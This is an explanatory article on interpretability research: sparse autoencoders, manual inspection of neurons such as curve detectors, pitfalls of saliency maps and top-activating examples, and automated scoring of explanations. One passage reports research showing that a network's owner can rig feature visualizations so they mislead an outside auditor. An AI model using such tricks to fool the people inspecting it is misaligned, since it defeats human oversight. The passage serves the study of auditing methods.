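# Human inspection and automated metrics in interpretability research

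## What researchers inspect in a neural network, and why there is too much of it

Interpretability research studies what the internal parts of a neural network do. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and the training procedure. Training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each part computes, but it produces no description of what those parts do. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers therefore know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but still cannot say why those operations lead to the behaviour they see.

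Researchers began by looking at one part of a network at a time and writing down what seemed to activate it. Networks are now too large for this, and researchers use automated scores, trained classifiers and AI agents for much of the work. Particle physicists made a similar change in the twentieth century, when they went from examining photographs of single events to counting events statistically. With both methods, they reported things that were not there and missed real ones.

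### Neurons and activations

A neuron is a single unit of a network. It takes numbers from the layer before it, does a small calculation and outputs one number, its activation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has one activation per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the ideal case of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the token is the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. In the sentence "The blue car passed the red one", only "blue" would produce a large activation. If researchers changed that activation and the model's output also moved towards or away from blue things, they could fairly conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue.

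A researcher with access to a neural network can easily record every activation at once and silence or stimulate any neuron, whereas a neuroscientist can record only some of the cells in a living brain. But the number of activations makes them hard to inspect. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of interpretability tools for Alibaba's Qwen language models, covers one model with 64 layers, each of which passes on 5,120 numbers per token. That makes 327,680 numbers per token, or about 328 million for a text of a thousand tokens.

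### Top-activating examples

Because 328 million numbers are too many to read, researchers usually take one neuron, run a large body of text through the network, and print the passages that activate the neuron most. These passages are called its top-activating examples. A person or a machine then looks for what they have in common.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *DECODE*. If the activations peak on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the common thread is mathematics. If they peak on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", it is misspelling, regardless of what the words mean. The reader's short written description of the common thread is called an explanation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, insist that an explanation is only a hypothesis until someone tests it, for instance by checking whether it predicts activations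 on new text.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Unlike the "blue" neuron, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they appear to respond to several unrelated things. An observer cannot tell from such a neuron's activation alone which of those things is present. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. In an older image model, a single neuron responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

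One reply is that the neuron is the wrong thing to look at. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, whether in one neuron or in a direction across many. A direction is a pattern of activations in fixed proportions across neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting these patterns overlap.

A made-up case shows how that could work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the text can have three properties worth recording: Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language. There are too few neurons to give each property its own, but each can have its own pair of activations:

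- Arabic script: (1, 0)
- DNA sequences: (−0.5, 0.87)
- legal language: (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn on paper, the three pairs are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. The test for a property multiplies the layer's two activations by that property's pair, entry by entry, and adds the results. On Arabic text, the test gives 1 for Arabic and −0.5 for each of the others, so the rule "above zero means present" gives the correct answer. On a legal document in Arabic, the tests for Arabic and legal text each drop to 0.5. If all three properties occur at once, the pairs cancel to zero and the information is lost. The scheme works only because the properties rarely occur together. Someone who watched only the first neuron would see its activation change for Arabic, DNA and legal text, and would call it polysemantic.

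Superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and in 2026 researchers still dispute how far it explains what they see in neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap in this way, researchers must separate them without knowing in advance what they are. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few candidate features from a large learned list.

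Bricken and colleagues applied one to a layer of 512 neurons, with a list of 4,096 items. The first half of their SAE takes the 512 activations, written together as x, and computes a strength f for every item on the list, replacing any negative result with zero. The second half multiplies each strength by that item's direction d, a fixed pattern of 512 numbers, and adds everything up:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

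Here b is the same for every input. Training reduces both the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations and the sum of the strengths, with the latter multiplied by a weight that the researcher picks. The second term penalizes using many items at once, so most strengths settle at zero. Kim and colleagues say that typically under 1% of items are in use on any one input.

When it works, the method produces a list of items that are easier to describe than neurons. One of the 4,096 items activated strongly on Arabic script, and others on DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. No single neuron in the layer represented Arabic script, so a search neuron by neuron would have missed it. Researchers generally call these items features too, though strictly they are only candidate features. For example, 168 of the 4,096 never activated on any of 100 million examples. In *Gemma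 Scope 2*, a similar tool set for Google's Gemma models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call the items "latents" to distinguish them from whatever features the network really has.

### The problem of scale

An SAE makes the parts of a network easier to read, but it also gives researchers more of them to inspect. According to Kim and colleagues, SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, while studies that check features by hand often cover about a hundred. That is about 0.6% of the features in the smallest of these SAEs and 0.04% in the largest.

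Even for a tiny model with 512 neurons, inspection by hand covered only a small share of the features. Bricken and colleagues had one person score features and neurons, and the work was so slow that the total came to 162. Even if all 162 had been features, that would be under 4% of the 4,096 features.

An SAE reads activations at only one place in one layer, so covering a whole model takes many of them. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 16,000 and 256,000 features at three places in every layer of five models, and some with a million features at selected layers. *Qwen-Scope* has about 80,000 features for each layer of the 64-layer Qwen model, or some 5 million for that model alone. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* likewise refers to "millions" of features in a Gemma model, and a sentence as plain as "I like cats" is enough to trigger one of them.

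Each expert in the study by Kim and colleagues assessed between 85 and 106 features in about two hours. At 100 features every two hours, one person would need about 5,200 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, to assess an SAE of 262,144 features. The 5 million features of the Qwen model would take about fifty years.

These totals depend partly on how long the researcher decides to make the list. Bricken and colleagues trained lists of 512 to 131,072 items on the same 512 neurons. Longer lists separate finer distinctions but take more time to read, and nobody has time to go through all of a long one.

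A random sample of a hundred features is enough to estimate roughly what share of the whole list makes sense to a reader. If half of the sample does, the share for the whole list is probably between 40% and 60%. A sample of this size is much less useful for finding features on a particular topic. If one feature in a thousand had to do with deception, an SAE of 262,144 features would contain about 262 of them, but a random sample of a hundred would include none about nine times in ten.

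### Four ways of working

Researchers now have four main ways of dealing with all this material, and they often combine them.

| Way of working | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A person looking | Examples for one neuron or feature, with the activations marked | An explanation in words, and a judgement of how well it fits |
| A score for explanations | An explanation, and the true activations on a set of inputs | A number for how well the explanation predicts the activations |
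| A trained detector | Activations on inputs that carry labels for a chosen property | A classifier that flags the property in new inputs |
| An AI agent that runs the study | A question, access to the network, and tools for experiments | A written conclusion, with the experiments behind it |

A person inspecting a feature needs only a page of examples and can notice a pattern that nobody thought to look for, but each feature takes a minute or more.

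Automated scoring usually takes two steps, both done by language models. In the version Barez and colleagues describe, one model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes an explanation, such as "this feature activates on Python code for reading and writing files." A second model uses only this explanation to guess the activations on new text. A formula then compares the guesses with the real activations. The most familiar choice is correlation, where 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones and 0 means no relation.

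When looking or scoring, researchers start with a part of the network and ask what it does. To build a detector, which the research literature usually calls a probe, they start with a property and ask where it shows in the activations. Someone first has to label data for that property, for example by marking the nouns in a set of sentences, so a detector can't find a property that nobody has labeled. Training then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for nouns and low for everything else. In a new sentence, the detector flags every word whose sum passes a threshold.

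An interpretability agent carries out a series of such steps. It might guess that a feature responds to French, write sentences in French and Spanish, run them through the network, and find high activations on both. It would then change its guess to Romance languages and test Italian. A human researcher would work in much the same way, but the agent can repeat the process for thousands of features and decide for itself when the evidence is good enough.

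### Two kinds of error

Any of these methods can produce a false discovery, which is a report of a structure that is not there, such as an explanation for a feature whose activations follow no pattern. They can also fail to report a real structure, which is called a missed discovery, either by rejecting it or by never examining it.

Setting a higher bar for the evidence reduces false reports but increases misses. The Arabic-script feature illustrates this well because a computer can check from the characters alone whether a token is Arabic. Bricken and colleagues found that only 25% of tokens were in Arabic script where the feature was barely active, compared with 98% where its activation was above 5. Someone using the feature to find Arabic text could therefore count only activations above 5 and make almost no false reports, but they would miss every Arabic token with a weaker activation.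 Counting all activations would recover those tokens but also bring in a good deal of text that is not Arabic. It would still miss some Arabic text, because in a handful of examples the feature was inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-" and a different feature was active instead.

Checking more features creates the same conflict between missing real patterns and reporting false ones, even when the standard for accepting a pattern stays fixed. Suppose half of an SAE's 262,144 features have a real pattern, and a check wrongly accepts 1% of the patternless features and wrongly rejects 20% of the real ones. A person who applies the check to 100 random features will make 0.5 false discoveries on average and leave about 131,000 real features unreported, nearly all because they were never inspected. A machine that applies the same check to every feature will miss only about 26,000 real features, but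 will report about 1,300 patterns that do not exist.

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, which raising or lowering the bar cannot do. But it is hard to tell when both have fallen, because counting either error requires a correct list of what the network contains, and no such list exists for a trained language model. The exceptions are small artificial networks. Sharkey and colleagues describe some whose weights people set by hand or generate from a simple program, so the correct list is known before testing.

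## Inspection by eye: how it is done, what it finds and how it misleads

A person inspecting a neuron has no correct list of features to check against, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence. Researchers developed most of the procedure on networks that classify images, where a reader can quickly see what a page of examples has in common. One well-documented case is a family of ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argued in *Curve Detectors* that each of the ten detects curves at its own orientation. They did most of their detailed work on neuron 379 in layer 3b.

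### The steps of an inspection

An inspection usually starts with top-activating examples. For neuron 379, these were photographs containing a curve at one orientation. Many showed clocks, so someone who looked only at these examples could have called the neuron a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues therefore also sampled photographs at lower activations. In photographs that activated the neuron weakly, the curves were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Most photographs that brought it to the verge of activating had straight lines or no arcs at all.

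The next step is to create an image that strongly activates the neuron. Researchers start with random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, change each pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. They call the resulting image a feature visualization. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that this image shows what causes the neuron to activate, because the procedure adds only what raises the activation. Neuron 379 always produced a curve, even when the researchers set the procedure to favor varied images. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars produces images with parts of each.

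Researchers can also read the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one neuron's activation raises or lowers another's. Layer 3b gets much of its input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. The weights from one of these detectors to a curve neuron in 3b form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each nearby position in the image. If the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron activates most when the earlier one detects a short piece of curve at every point along that arc. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. The curve neurons connect to later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, all of which could use information about curves.

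By now the researcher has a testable hypothesis that neuron 379 activates on curves at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. To test it, Cammarata and colleagues drew curves and varied one property at a time. Some of these drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet photographs. Drawings of sharp corners produced weaker activations, which rose as the researchers rounded the corners into arcs. When they rotated a photograph that activated one of the ten neurons, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

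As a last test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, rebuilt the neurons by setting every weight of a small network by hand, following their account of how the originals work. The activations of the handmade neurons came close to those of the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

### How good the evidence for curve detectors is

Olah and colleagues count seven lines of evidence. Each one counts against a different way in which the hypothesis could be wrong.

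| Evidence | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Synthesized images show curves | The neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves, such as clock faces |
| Top-activating photographs contain curves | The synthesized images have little to do with real photographs |
| Drawn curves activate the neuron | Colour, texture or background is responsible |
| Rotating a photograph passes the activation to the next neuron | The ten neurons respond to unrelated things |
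| The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves | The neuron has a second, unrelated cause of activation |
| The outgoing weights lead to neurons for curved shapes | The network makes no use of the information |
| Handmade neurons behave like the real ones | The account of the mechanism leaves out something important |

In a stricter check, Nick Cammarata labeled more than 800 of the photographs without seeing the activations. He sorted them into four groups: a curve, an imperfect curve, no curve, and a curve at least 45 degrees off. The labels matched the activations well, and a strong activation reliably meant a curve. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and the weak and inactive cases are so numerous that they appear to contain most of the curves. Cammarata and colleagues suspected labeling errors and gave no figure for the share of all curves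 that the neuron detects.

The researchers also measured how much of the neuron's total activation comes from curves, a measure that gives strong activations more weight. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. The researchers attributed the rest to labeling errors and noise, with some evidence. After labeling hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could not tell faint curves from illusions. When the team visualized which earlier neurons had contributed to the activation, faint curves appeared in many photographs labeled as something else. However, this check is itself a feature visualization, so it is only as reliable as that method.

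Some observations did not fit the simple description. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations. The neurons also responded to short lines at right angles to the curve, and nobody knew why. In the next layer, a neuron that seemed to detect upward curves, but also responded oddly at two other angles, turned out to activate on the rims of cups and pans. Cammarata and colleagues admit that whether to call it a curve detector or a cup detector is partly subjective.

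They had expected the study to take a week, but it took months. They say they had understood the basics at first glance, so the investigation mostly confirmed a quick impression. That is encouraging, but they had picked curves partly because curves are easy to draw and the neurons sit only a few layers from the input. A neuron for dog heads is much harder to test this way. Looking at single neurons also missed features in the same network. When Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers, at least some neurons that earlier researchers could not interpret were found to contribute to features that people can describe.

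### The argument for looking

Olah and Jermyn argue in their 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that interpretability researchers should treat observations like these as results in their own right. They say young sciences often begin with qualitative discoveries and learn to measure later. For example, biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells.

Part of their argument is that a summary statistic hides most of what is in the data. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each has eleven points, and all four share these values, apart from tiny differences in the decimals:

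- mean of x: 9, with a standard deviation of 3.32
- mean of y: 7.50, with a standard deviation of 2.03
- correlation between x and y: 0.82
- best-fitting straight line: y = 3 + 0.5x

Anyone who plots the four datasets sees immediately that they differ, which nobody could guess from the numbers they share. The first is a loose scatter around a line, and the second is a smooth arch. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line and one lies far off it. In the fourth, ten points have the same x, and the whole correlation comes from the eleventh.

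Olah and Jermyn say that some interpretability papers define a metric, measure it carefully and never establish that it tracks the property of interest. Their example comes from their own team. The penalty on the sum of an SAE's feature strengths makes those strengths too small, since any reduction lowers the penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to prevent this by replacing each strength x in the sum with (A/B) tanh(Bx), where A and B are constants. The tanh function rises in step with x at first and then levels off. With A and B both set to 1, a strength of 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the sum, but a strength of 3 adds 0.995 and a strength of 6 adds 1.000, so shrinking a strongly active feature would barely reduce the penalty.

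The new penalty did better on the two usual statistics, often by a wide margin. These are the number of features active on each input and how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active too often, some on more than 10% of inputs. Changing A, B and the design of the SAE did not solve it, and they dropped the idea.

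Less than a year later, the team was using a tanh penalty again. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a training recipe that combines the penalty with a threshold below which a feature's strength counts as zero, and does not explain the return to tanh. The earlier inspection had revealed a fault that did not show up in two statistics, but it evidently did not rule out tanh penalties in general. The researchers also needed a third statistic, the frequency of each feature, to find the cause of the fault.

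Olah and Jermyn also argue that a statistic can only help researchers choose among ideas they already have, whereas a rich picture may suggest a new one. In a mature field, a single number can often decide between a few known hypotheses, such as general relativity and one specific rival. Interpretability researchers do not yet know which hypotheses to consider, and they disagree even about whether "feature" is a useful concept. Olah and Jermyn compare them to a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain why the Sun shines, who could not have arrived at nuclear physics by testing the explanations known at the time.

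Without a significance test, researchers need another way to tell a real pattern from an imaginary one. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so complex that neither noise nor the measuring method could have produced it. Their example is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawings of cells, since a flaw in a lens can distort an image but cannot produce rows of little chambers. They apply the same reasoning to the weights between curve detectors. Random numbers would not line up along a curve, though people can still argue about what the arrangement means.

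They add that such a pattern is convincing even if someone cherry-picked it, since Hooke's cells would be real no matter how many dull specimens he had looked at first. Particle physicists have reasoned similarly about "golden events", single photographs clear enough to prove that a new particle exists.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that a vivid picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They compared visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people reveal their own preoccupations by describing what they see in an inkblot. They wanted researchers to use what they see to form a hypothesis that could turn out false, then test it with numbers. In one of their examples, a neuron responds to random static. The synthesized "best" image for it may be a plain gray square, because gray is the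 average of all static, although no actual static looks like that.

Olah and Jermyn agree that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Their criterion rules out chance as the source of a complex pattern, but the pattern can still come from something other than the network. They give the example of saliency maps, where much of the structure comes from the input image.

### Saliency maps that survive a random network

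A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other kinds multiply the gradient by the pixel's value or, like Guided Backprop, discard negative numbers during the calculation.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with a null baseline, the result a method gives when there is nothing to find. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network performs no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

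In the random-weights test, maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed, while maps from Guided Backprop and a related method stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. The results for gradient-times-pixel and a more elaborate relative, Integrated Gradients, depended on how the maps were compared. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several groups of layers had been randomized. But the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive lost all correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers were random. This simple statistic detected a change that people looking at the maps would probably have missed.

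The bird remains visible because its shape is already in the photograph. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero. The map is therefore blank outside the digit and shows the digit's shape for any network. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

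Later papers disputed how much the test proves about each method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. It used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed, and their maps highlighted the correct object and looked different for a random network. This makes sense if the original photographs mostly had one main object, because a map that only traces outlines will then seem to mark the right thing.

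Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method whose maps are pure noise does very well on the randomization test. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on whether their pixels vary together. The pixels of two unrelated noise maps do not, so the measured change is large and the method passes. They also argued that a good map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are random. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. When they covered parts of the image to see which ones affected the output, Guided Backprop identified those parts better than several methods that had done well on the randomization test.

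These are good reasons not to rank saliency methods by this test alone. But they don't account for maps that stay the same when every layer is random, or show that judging maps by eye is reliable. Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should be sensitive to what the network has learned.

### Sentences that agree by accident

Researchers can make the same mistake with plain top-activating examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined BERT, an early Google language model that represents a sentence as 768 activations in its final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top-activating examples for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Among Wikipedia passages, the top examples were about events on a particular date. Among sentences from novels, the top examples described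 someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have reached a confident explanation that the other two contradicted.

To find out how common this is, the team showed two annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Each set contained either the top-activating sentences for one neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction across all 768 neurons, or random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random or top-activating.

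| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found fewer patterns in the random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But they found patterns as often in random directions as in neurons, so finding a pattern in a neuron is not evidence that the neuron has a special role. The patterns also changed with the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four text collections.

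Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. If we treat the 768 activations as coordinates, sentences with similar content lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together, so they resemble each other. In a different collection, the furthest sentences lie in a different part of the space and have something else in common. The resemblance reflects real structure in the network, but not a property of neuron 221.

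The experiment does not rule out meaningful directions in BERT. The researchers found words whose frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction. This was true of 27% of the neuron-word pairs they checked in the novels, but only 7.4% showed the pattern in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. A random direction is also an imperfect null baseline, because the activations projected onto it still come from a trained network. Other researchers have since tested SAEs against a stricter baseline, a network with random weights.

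Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several collections of text, which would have exposed the mistake about neuron 221. This would not catch every bad explanation, because top-activating examples show only what happens when the activation is high. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a neuron activates only on the dogs and the cat, "pets" and "animals" both fit all its top examples. Only someone who also looks at the other three pictures can tell that "animals" is too broad. People who judge explanations often see only the top examples.

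### Feature visualizations under someone else's control

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that whoever controls a network can make its synthesized images depict anything. These images can therefore mislead, even though they do not depend on a choice of photographs or texts.

Their method works because synthesized images look different from photographs at every stage, from the initial noise to the final result. Suppose one neuron responds to feathers and another to donuts. The researchers added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesized images, and wired it to a new neuron. When the input is a photograph, the classifier blocks the donut signal and the new neuron copies the feather neuron. When the input is synthesized, the classifier blocks the feather signal instead. In normal use the new neuron detects feathers, but anyone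 who visualizes it gets an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues used a classifier to manipulate the visualization of every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the wiring, they made a neuron's visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. Their second technique needs no classifier. Synthesized images usually activate neurons much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that respond only above a threshold that photographs never reach. In one layer of another network, they gave all 512 neurons nearly the same visualization without any loss of accuracy.

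A company could in principle use such tricks to deceive an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues think this may rarely be plausible, and they also studied a network that nobody had tampered with, InceptionV1. They visualized neurons in its last layer, where the correct answer is known because each neuron stands for one category. If the visualization for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category. The visualizations scored close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. In many of the low-scoring layers, photographs of cats produced activations no closer to those for a synthesized cat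 than to those for photographs of pizza.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualization cannot guarantee accurate predictions of a neuron's activations on other images. At best, it shows the inputs with the highest and lowest activations. Suppose a neuron's activations range from 0 to 1. Someone who guesses 0.5 for every other image will never be wrong by more than 0.5. No rule for predicting activations from the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a possible neuron with the same extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 for some image. Feature visualization cannot guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

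This result is about the worst case, and visualizations of real neurons may be more reliable. Still, it means that evidence about ordinary activations has to come from sources other than feature visualizations. In the curve study, it came from the photographs at every level of activation, the drawings and the weights. Without these, the visualizations of neuron 379 would have been weak evidence, despite what *Zoom In* says about causes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualizations for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

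### How well people predict a neuron's activation

If looking at images gives people a correct idea of a neuron, they should be able to predict how it will respond to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They ran two laboratory experiments, one with 10 people and one with 23. Participants studied images that activated a neuron in InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs they thought activated it more.

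Participants were right 82% of the time when they had synthesized images to study and 92% when they had ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people with no images to study did little better. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline, but participants who used them were also faster and more confident. With a single image to study, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesized images and 73% for photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Neurons that seemed especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

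These scores are close to the best one could hope for, because one of the two new photographs always had a very high activation and the other a very low one. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more. To answer correctly, they needed to know which part of the photograph the neuron responded to.

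The study recruited 323 people online, and two of its authors also took part as experts. Online participants who saw no example images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most. The supposedly causal synthesized images raised this to 67%, but photographs and other kinds of examples did about as well, at 66% to 67%. Careless participants are unlikely to explain the poor results, because the earlier advantage of photographs reappeared when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the easier task online.

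People thus learned from examples to recognize what strongly activates a neuron, but learned much less about which part of an image was responsible. Similarly, someone looking at the photographs of clocks alone can't tell whether the neuron detects clocks or curves. Cammarata and colleagues could tell because they could draw curves without clocks.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a large study with human participants, found no practically relevant difference in how easy neurons were to understand across the image models it compared, whatever their size or the amount of training data. Larger networks might have been expected to do better because they have more neurons and so less need to use one neuron for several features. Instead, larger models gave researchers more neurons to inspect without making each one easier to understand.

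## Automated scoring of explanations

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, rather than people, to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. The researchers then used GPT-4 again to test how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activations. Most later scoring methods adapt this procedure.

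### Explain, simulate, score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes for a university class:

1. The researchers run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and pick out the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. GPT-4 reads these texts, with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "French text".
3. A separate run of GPT-4, called the simulator, gets the explanation and some test texts without their activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token.

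The simulator assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and its prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. If it gives 0 a probability of 70% and 10 a probability of 30%, the prediction is 3.

The score is the correlation between the simulated and the real activations. If aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the test tokens, the formula is:

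r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulated ones are 0, 1, 5 and 2. The numerator of their correlation is 24 and the denominator is √(43 × 14), or about 24.5, so the score is 0.98. Doubling every simulated activation would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions.

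Most neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample of texts may contain no activations to predict. The team therefore also calculated scores using top-and-random sampling, which mixes top-activating texts with random ones. The scores that OpenAI released used five of each.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much its predictions of the next token changed. They compared this with the change when they replaced every activation with the neuron's average:

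ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with average activations)

A score of 1 means that the model behaves exactly as usual with the simulated activations, and 0 means that they are no better than a constant. This score takes much more computing to calculate, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, since GPT-4 might have been writing explanations that helped the simulator but made no sense to a reader.

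OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and that most of the more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores were lower for later layers and for larger models. GPT-4 could raise a score by thinking of possible counterexamples and revising its explanation after seeing the activations on them. AI agents have since extended this process much further.

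The team got far higher scores by explaining directions instead of single neurons. They started from random directions in one layer and repeatedly adjusted each one to fit its explanation better. These directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The gap would make sense if the network stores features in directions across many neurons. But adjusting the directions to increase the score also favors any that score well because of faults in the metric.

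### Other ways to test an explanation

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute for an SAE with hundreds of thousands of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five tests that take less compute, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a passage, and answers whether anything in the passage fits the explanation. The correct answer is yes if the feature activates on the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model answers whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

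Both tests need only one answer per passage. Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on activating passages, where the correct answer is yes, and its accuracy on the others, where the correct answer is no. Guessing gives 50%. Neither test checks whether an explanation predicts how strong an activation will be.

Another approach is to test an explanation on newly written text. In Summarize and Score, a method Atkinson and Feucht describe, a language model writes passages that fit the explanation. The researchers run these passages and a set of unrelated ones through the network. The score is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, in standard deviations. To test the method, its developers built artificial units that each responded to a known topic. It identified 88% of the topics, or about 67% when the text was less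 suitable or had a lot of added noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are too high, because the search text came from the same data set as the topics.

Testing a neuron on new passages written to fit an explanation is a good way to expose an explanation that is too broad. If the explanation is "French text" but the neuron activates on only some French text, a range of French passages will probably include some that leave it inactive. But the same test can miss an explanation that is too narrow. If the neuron activates on all Romance languages, "French text" still gets an excellent score because the test includes no passages in Spanish.

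All these tests concern what activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The explanation "activates on periods" would get the same score in either case.

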